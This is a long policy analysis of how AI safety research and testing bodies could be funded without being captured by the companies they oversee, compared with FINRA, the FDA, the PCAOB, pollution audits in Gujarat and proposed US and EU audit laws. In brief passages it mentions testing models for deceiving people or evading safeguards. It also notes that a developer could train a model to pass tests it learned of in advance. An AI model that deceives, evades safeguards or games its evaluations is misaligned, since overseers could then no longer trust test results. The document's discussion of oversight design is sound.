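| Type of gambling | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online betting, casino games and bingo | 1.1% |
| Betting shops and casinos | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls and arcades | 0.2% |
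| Society lotteries (which raise money for good causes) | 0.1% |

The rates differ because the government considered both the harm linked to each kind of gambling and the cost of running it. A betting shop has rent and staff to pay that a website doesn't. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with half for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research.

UKRI runs the research programme, so a gambling company now pays its share without choosing the topic or the scientist. It also can't pay less the next year because it disliked a study. This removes the main weakness of voluntary donations without relying on companies to behave well.

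The gambling industry's trade association objected that its larger members already gave generously, and companies with betting shops and casinos complained about the extra cost. Some charities that had relied on donations feared losing their income before the new system was ready. A percentage levy raises more when people gamble more, so its recipients gain from the activity they are supposed to make safer. The research share is probably too small to affect a scientist's conclusions, but a treatment service that depends on the levy might be reluctant to call for a much smaller industry.

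The change also gave ministers more power. They set the levy rates and divide the money between research, prevention and treatment. Government bodies now do most of the spending, which an outside charity used to do. The main protection for research is now the Haldane principle, which is weak because ministers need only "have regard to" it. A levy protects researchers from the companies, but they still need something like ARIA's legal status to protect them from the minister.

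For AI safety research, even a low rate could raise a useful amount. As an invented example, if frontier companies earned £4 billion a year from British customers, a 0.25% levy on all of them would raise £10 million a year, nearly twice OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. The real calculation would be harder. Gambling companies need a licence to serve British customers, which gives the government a list of whom to charge and a penalty for not paying, but AI companies need no such licence. Much of their British revenue also comes through other firms that build products on their models.

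A research levy would also have to allow for companies' contributions in kind. A public funder can't buy access to an unreleased model if its maker refuses to sell it, and some alignment experiments can only be done inside a frontier company. A government could let companies offer computing power and model access on top of the levy, but not instead of it. Researchers would then have enough money to continue working with publicly available models if a company withdrew its help.

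## Can a testing or standards body be paid for by the industry it oversees?

A research funder can take company money through a levy or a shared institute and still remain somewhat independent of the companies. This is harder for a testing body, because it judges the products of the companies that pay it. It also needs more money, since it has to compete with AI companies for engineers and run large models for weeks at a time. In 2026, some AI companies offered to pay for this work.

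### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and gets most of its money from their fees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

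The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. At first they would consult developers when designing the tests. Later they would write tests that developers had never seen and so couldn't train a model to pass. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

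Hassabis didn't say who would decide that the process had been shown to work. If a board strongly influenced by the developers made that decision, the voluntary stage could last a long time. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise roadmap to compulsory ones.

The essay also doesn't specify how many board members would be independent. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, but two professors on a board of fifteen could meet that description. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on an interview with Hassabis, describes a board with an independent majority. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

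The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI reacted warmly. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block models from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Within a week, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Under that plan, Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help the AI companies set the standards, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). This would have given banks a formal role in counterbalancing the developers, at least on cybersecurity.

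The federal plan stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of later reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), the three had been holding working-group meetings since July, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the leading developers would have to set up a standards body even without government support.

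On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI had confirmed the joint work on the record nine days earlier, but most of the details come from unnamed sources.

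By those accounts, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into definite requirements, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that SAFA's enforcement powers were also undefined. One possible chief executive was Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, who had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines Americans can buy. Paul Christiano, who already serves two other AI bodies, was on the list of possible scientific advisers.

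A separate government initiative has moved faster. On 29 September, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "almost a constitution". David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry*). The accord creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

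On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SAFA had not announced a launch by then. If both timetables hold, the companies will have chosen their auditors before SAFA can accredit any.

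### What the companies' money might influence

The fullest critique of the July proposal is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution, two American think tanks. They think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable choice, but they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that an independent majority on the board would be enough. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but public representatives can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so the balance may shift while the seat count stays the same, which the article calls "composition drift".

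Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts and fund each differently. Deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested" should involve no money from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations, for instance RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, alongside a civil rights group.

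Keeping company money out of standard-setting looks affordable. Writing a standard takes experts' time, meetings and some trial runs, which a government or foundation could cover for much less than the cost of testing every new model. The article is less clear about who would pay for that testing. It does propose that any agreement should combine several years of company funding with access to the company's models, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either. Shared tools also need some protection, because if companies pay for software that measures hacking skill well and persuasion badly, testers will probably learn more about hacking than about persuasion.

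Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Stigler would have expected large firms to write rules that their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

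Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by exempting start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. SAFA was not expected to cover Meta or most open-source developers in its first round either. But the body itself would decide where the frontier begins. If a small company's new model came close to the leaders, lowering the threshold slightly would subject it to a month of testing just as it became a serious competitor. An open-source developer might have more trouble with a rule written for models that one company controls after release. The case for keeping company money out of standard-setting applies to the threshold as much as to the tests.

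Supporters mainly argue that the alternative was worse. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure. A standards body would have tested the models against published rules before release. It could also pay higher salaries than a government department can. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders thought the American government's testing centre had too little expertise and money for the newest systems.

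The argument about pay is strong, but it supports any well-funded body, including one funded by a compulsory levy. Speed has been less impressive so far, since the year was almost over and the body had not launched. A standards body would also leave the government's export-control powers intact, as TechCentral points out, so the White House could still block a model that had passed every test. However, the body could offer a respected test result that would make a block harder to justify.

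Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act. A private body might also help a president who wanted to avoid responsibility for AI safety.

### How FINRA works

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress let stockbrokers form associations to police themselves under the SEC. Nearly every American broker that deals with the public has to belong. FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms pay it fees based on measures such as revenue, staff and trading volume. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

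If a broker lies to sell a pensioner a risky investment, FINRA's staff can investigate and bring a case before a panel, which usually includes people from the industry. The broker can appeal to a higher committee within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, must approve most of its rules, and can rewrite them. The brokerage Alpine Securities sued FINRA, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

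A frontier AI body would have only a handful of members, while FINRA has thousands. A broker that pays even 2% of FINRA's income can't do much harm by objecting to a decision, because the other members would keep paying. Small brokers also elect some of FINRA's governors, so the largest firms don't automatically speak for the whole industry. SAFA's three founders would make up most of the American frontier AI industry, and each might pay a third of its costs.

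SAFA would also have no public regulator above it. The SEC can overrule FINRA when FINRA is too soft on its members, though only if the SEC is paying attention. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, which helps explain why the July plan used it. But the SEC's expertise is in securities, and it would have had to learn how to judge the quality of AI tests.

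Compulsory membership may be FINRA's most important advantage. A broker who leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas an AI company that left SAFA could still release its model. Its customers might be alarmed and insurers might charge it more, but these pressures work only if outsiders find out why the company left.

The lack of government supervision also creates a legal problem. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact not to release models that fail a shared test could look like such an agreement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The White House accord provides for regular meetings on standards, but it is unclear whether that would protect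 the companies in court. Congress could settle the question by allowing joint safety standards under a public supervisor.

FINRA's own record is mixed, even with these advantages. Since 2022 it has been able to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found FINRA restricted no firm in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, and some brokerages may have changed their business to avoid the label. But Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, is also critical, and his view carries some weight because he brought its cases. He thinks its fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to obey the rules.

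### Drug companies and the FDA

A government can also charge an industry for testing and do the testing itself. American drug companies have paid the FDA to review new medicines since 1992. Before then, the companies complained of long delays, and patients with AIDS and other serious diseases campaigned for faster access. Congress let the FDA charge fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. It now aims to decide most standard applications within about ten to twelve months.

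A company pays the FDA to review its drug whether or not the drug is approved. In 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, on top of yearly charges for drugs already on sale. Industry fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. If a company refuses to pay, the FDA won't review its application, and the company can't legally sell a new drug without approval. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, traces the FDA's power to this control over entry to the market.

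The fees have almost certainly helped speed up reviews. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that the typical review took more than three years in 1983 and less than one by 2017. Other reforms during those years also saved time, so the fees account for only part of the reduction.

The evidence on safety is less settled. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Very few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate was imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the result using their own data. If the finding is right, the problem came from the deadline more than from who paid.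 Hassabis's 30-day review could create a similar rush, particularly if testers find something strange in the last few days.

Faster approval also saves lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, they put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at about 56,000 years. An AI tester may face a worse trade-off. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

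#### A negotiation every five years

The legal authority for the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials meet with the industry for months to agree on fees, deadlines and how the agency will use the money. They also consult patients and publish minutes. Congress then receives a finished package that it must pass before the authority expires, because the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers if the fees lapsed.

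This process gives individual companies little influence over a particular review, but the industry as a whole has much more influence over the FDA's priorities. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring them after approval, although both jobs protect patients. Congress loosened the restriction in 2002 and removed most of what remained in 2007, after Merck had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx over heart risks.

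An AI levy on the same terms might pay generously for quick tests before release and leave nothing for studying how models behave afterwards. Drafters could avoid this by letting the testing body decide how to divide the money. They could also make the levy permanent, with a regular review of the rate, so that companies couldn't gain by waiting for it to expire.

### The audit regulator

American auditing is closer to frontier AI in structure, with four firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) auditing nearly all of the largest listed companies. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor failed as a result, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget.

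The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, gets most of its money from a compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers. Listed companies pay roughly in proportion to their market value. Auditors contribute very little, so KPMG can't punish the PCAOB for a harsh inspection by withholding its share. The charge is split among thousands of payers, and investors in those companies benefit from honest accounts.

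The PCAOB has been willing to embarrass the firms it inspects. In its 2023 inspections it found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined, though it deliberately picks riskier ones. Some evidence also suggests that its inspections improve audits. Several countries refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this is better evidence than exists for most regulators.

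Secure funding didn't stop KPMG from finding out which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection lists with him. Over the next two years another PCAOB employee, who hoped to work at KPMG, leaked more. KPMG staff used the lists to review those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle an SEC case over its use of the leaks and over cheating in training exams. An AI company that learned which tests were coming could train its model to pass them, and outsiders might never notice.

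The levy did not protect the PCAOB from politicians either. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the strong removal protection Congress had given the board's members, and since then the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, in 2021, soon after President Biden's appointee became SEC chair. In 2025 the next PCAOB chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of President Trump's new SEC chair. That year the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the idea. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about a tenth.

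FINRA is better protected because the SEC doesn't choose its governors and can remove them only for serious misconduct, so a new president can't replace its leadership in the same way. An AI body modeled on FINRA would be more independent of the White House, while one modeled on the PCAOB would be more independent of the companies. Lawmakers could combine the two models by funding the body through a compulsory charge, like the PCAOB's, and giving it a board that neither the president nor the companies paying the charge appoint. But if the board could block releases, the president might be able to dismiss its members under *Slaughter*.

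### New York's AI office

New York is setting up an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Those companies already pay for the department through yearly assessments. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, appears to extend this arrangement to large AI developers, who would share the cost of the new office in proportions the department sets.

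This funding is compulsory, so a developer couldn't cancel its contribution after a critical report. But the state legislature still has to authorise the department's spending each year, and the governor chooses the department's head with the state senate's consent. The office's funding would therefore be safer from the companies than from the state government. The office mainly collects safety plans and incident reports, which costs far less than running large-scale tests, so the bill should be small for companies of this size. They may still argue over how to divide it, because only a few companies share it.

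The table compares the arrangements. SAFA's funding is an assumption based on Hassabis's proposal, since its founders have not published any terms.

| Body | Who pays | What happens if a payer refuses | Who controls the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | More than 3,000 brokers | It can lose its membership and its right to deal with the public | FINRA's board; the SEC oversees its fee rules |
| FDA drug review | Drug companies and taxpayers | The FDA doesn't review its application | Congress, after talks with industry |
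| PCAOB | Mostly listed companies | It breaks federal law | The SEC |
| New York's AI office | Apparently large AI developers | It owes the state money | State government |
| SAFA | Probably its member companies | Unclear; it may simply leave | Probably SAFA's board |

### When one of five payers stops paying

An invented example shows how much the legal basis of the payment matters. A testing body spends $200 million a year: $120 million on staff and $80 million on computing contracts it can't cancel. It has $100 million in reserve. Five AI companies pay according to their revenue: A pays $80 million, B $50 million, C $30 million, D $24 million and E $16 million. The body publishes a critical report on A's newest model, and A stops paying.

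If the payments are voluntary, the body can cover the first year's gap from its reserve, leaving $20 million. In the second year it is $60 million short. Its computing contracts are fixed, so it has to make up the whole amount by cutting half its staff.

The body could ask the other four companies to make up the difference, but each would have to pay two-thirds more than before. B's bill would rise to about $83 million, more than A ever paid, and B would be paying for tests that its largest rival had avoided. B might well leave too. The three smallest companies would then have to pay nearly three times their original share to keep the body at full size.

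Carrying out a threat usually hurts whoever made it, but A would save $80 million a year if it stopped paying. The risk of losing customers who heard why it had stopped might keep A paying, but the director can't be sure of that when deciding how to word the next report on A. The report may therefore be affected even if A never makes the threat.

Now suppose the $80 million is a statutory levy, with interest of 1% a month and a 25% penalty for late payment. The body again uses its reserve in the first year. At the end of that year a court orders A to pay the $80 million, plus $9.6 million in interest and a $20 million penalty.

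| | Voluntary payments | Statutory levy |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve after the first year | $20m | $20m |
| A then pays for the missed year | Nothing | $109.6m |
| What refusing does for A | Saves $80m a year | Costs $29.6m |
| The body's second year | $60m short; half the staff leave | Full budget, if A resumes paying |

A levy on the industry works only if the body's reserve lasts longer than a company's court challenge to the levy. With $40 million in reserve, the body would run short of money after six months, even if it were certain to win. The law should therefore require a company to pay before it disputes the amount, with a refund if it wins.

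Under a levy, A could also lobby the legislature to halve the rate, which would save the five companies a combined $100 million a year. All five would want the change, and hardly any voters would notice it. A legislature could make this harder by fixing the formula for several years and requiring an independent public estimate of testing costs before any change.

Spreading the charge over more payers would help further. Following the PCAOB's example, a government could charge the large businesses that use frontier models instead of the companies that make them. If 2,000 banks, hospitals, retailers and other firms shared the $200 million, the average bill would be $100,000 a year, and no single firm could threaten the body by refusing to pay. Many of them would also want strict tests. They would probably complain about paying for the safety of other companies' products, and the government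 would need a workable way to measure which firms use which models. But the testers could publish a damaging report about A without worrying about losing their funding.

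## Can certifiers be trusted when the firms they certify choose and pay them?

A company can usually replace a private certifier with a friendlier one, but it can't replace a levy-funded tester, even if it stops paying. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to find their own external auditors by the end of December 2026, and nothing announced so far would stop them from choosing different ones next year. An auditor who finds something unwelcome must then decide how to word it, knowing that the client may leave.

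Most industries try to manage the conflict of interest between certifiers and the firms that choose and pay them with codes of ethics and bans on some side work. In India, four economists tested what happens when firms no longer choose or pay their certifiers.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual arrangement, which resembled auditing almost everywhere else. The factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year for about a day, measured the pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

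The system had several formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), though a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

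The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, each factory was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

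In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of the re-check readings.

If an auditor reported 50 units where the re-check found 150, and re-checks of that pollutant had a standard deviation of 200, the gap was −0.5 standard deviations. The researchers averaged the gaps for water and air separately, then averaged the two figures. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

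Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees, from the factory | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
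| Re-checked dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59% over it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The re-checks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if careful factories had been aiming for that range to save money. Auditors seem to have preferred to report a narrow pass because it attracted less attention than a very low reading.

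The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories that hadn't hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the ones the board punished severely. Over 70% of readings more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a power cut, compared with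 fewer than 10% of readings slightly above the limit. Honest audits apparently led factories to pollute less when they risked severe punishment.

#### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in it got all the parts. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors hoping for more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

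Pay for accuracy began a year after the other parts of the new system. Reported pollution at factories in the system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at other factories. This is some evidence that the pay had an effect, but nobody randomly assigned its timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

The experiment also did not settle who should pay for audits in the long run, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the factories got their audits free. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

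Gujarat thought the results good enough to adopt the reforms. Its pollution control board approved random allocation of auditors, a preset fee and re-checks in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules ban other financial ties between auditors and the industries they audit, but do not mention the conflict of interest that payment itself can create. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, which could let firms choose their auditors again.

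### Credit ratings, breast implants and the 737 MAX

The Gujarat auditors mostly had to measure known pollutants with standard equipment. Certifiers have also failed at harder jobs, for reasons that random assignment would have only partly addressed.

Before 2008, banks that bundled home loans into securities paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies, and an agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at once. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion in mortgage securities to which it had given its top grade in 2006.

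The rating models failed here, and so did the system of letting issuers choose and pay their rating agencies. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues help separate these problems. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's monitoring team, which was less involved in winning business, judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the team that sold the ratings. Part of the problem, then, was that the agency didn't act on what some of its own staff could see. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

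In the breast implant scandal, the certifier's inspections were not thorough enough. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had chosen and paid, approved PIP's quality system for more than a decade. It announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial gel. It also didn't test the implants or compare how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it made. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

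TÜV Rheinland maintained, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Even a certifier that PIP had not chosen might well have missed the fraud if it did only what the law required. The EU's newer medical device rules require at least one surprise audit every five years.

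American law lets the aviation regulator, the FAA, delegate part of its job by authorising a company's employees to check some of the company's work. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. Flight software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed down the noses of two 737 MAX aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's flight-control software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents in that role reported undue pressure. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each new person in the role. FAA managers shared the blame. The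 committee found that they had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

### Illinois: an audit without a licensed auditor

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of frontier AI companies. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each company must hire a third party to audit it every year.

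The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The state doesn't license auditors, keep a list of approved ones or limit how long a developer can keep the same one.

These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm it partly owns or promising a bonus for a clean report. They wouldn't have stopped most of what went wrong in Gujarat, where an auditor's reward for leniency was another job the following year. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear how broadly a court would read the term. In October 2025, Deloitte announced that it would give more than 470,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. If Deloitte audited Anthropic, a court might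 have to decide whether that contract counted as a financial interest.

The audit is narrower than a safety test. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements. These include following a safety framework that the developer wrote, and a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly. The law gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

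Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor must list its staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must also sign, which puts at least one named person's reputation at risk. If the developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies the law covers have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who overlooks a violation.

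### Licensed verifiers

Other American proposals would have a public body approve the certifiers, which they usually call "independent verification organizations". California's version, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. Under the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier must be free of control by the company it assesses and must manage its conflicts of interest. The company can pay it "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing verifiers. The grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

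California's agency could punish a careless verifier, while Illinois has no special procedure for doing so. But hiring a verifier is voluntary, and firms would do it mainly because an audit may help them in a lawsuit, where the law treats it as relevant but not conclusive. Firms therefore want audits that look good to a judge, which may or may not be strict. An earlier draft of the California law would have created a dedicated commission to write standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. The final law gives this work to an existing agency with other duties.

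The federal draft of the Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire a verifier (DLA Piper, 2026) and required the verifier to hold a federal licence. A Virginia bill (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) gives licensing to the state's information technology agency. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*, still in committee, would create a similar licence.

A licence is useful because a verifier can lose it. Otherwise, these schemes keep the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where firms hired their own auditors, who also needed a certificate from the board.

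### Europe's notified bodies

EU product safety relies on notified bodies, organisations that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. TÜV Rheinland was acting as one when it certified PIP. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, notified bodies that assess AI systems must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their managers and assessors may not help to design, develop, market or use it, and may not do consultancy work that would compromise their judgement. The bodies must also carry liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability.

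The wording on independence is much stricter than in Illinois. The ban on ties to competitors could matter a lot, because a large cloud company may own part of one AI developer and compete with another. But the provider normally still picks the notified body and pays its fees. The main exceptions are certain biometric systems for police, for migration or asylum authorities, and for EU institutions. A public authority assesses those systems.

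Notified bodies don't certify frontier models. Among the uses the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, and providers that fully follow official European standards can choose to assess their own systems instead. For other listed uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, providers do their own assessments. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the outside assessment those products already need. General-purpose models have separate rules, which the Commission's AI Office enforces directly. A notified body might assess a face recognition product built on a frontier model, but that wouldn't certify the model itself.

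| Rule | Who approves the certifier | Who hires it | Does the company have to use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | The company, if it wants an audit | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The federal testing centre | The developer | Yes, but it could ignore the advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | A national authority | Usually the provider | Only for some high-risk systems; never for frontier models |

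### Five clients or five hundred

In all four schemes, the company being certified hires the certifier. This matters more when the certifier has few clients. If each client pays the same fee, losing one reduces the certifier's income by 20% when it has five clients and by 0.2% when it has 500.

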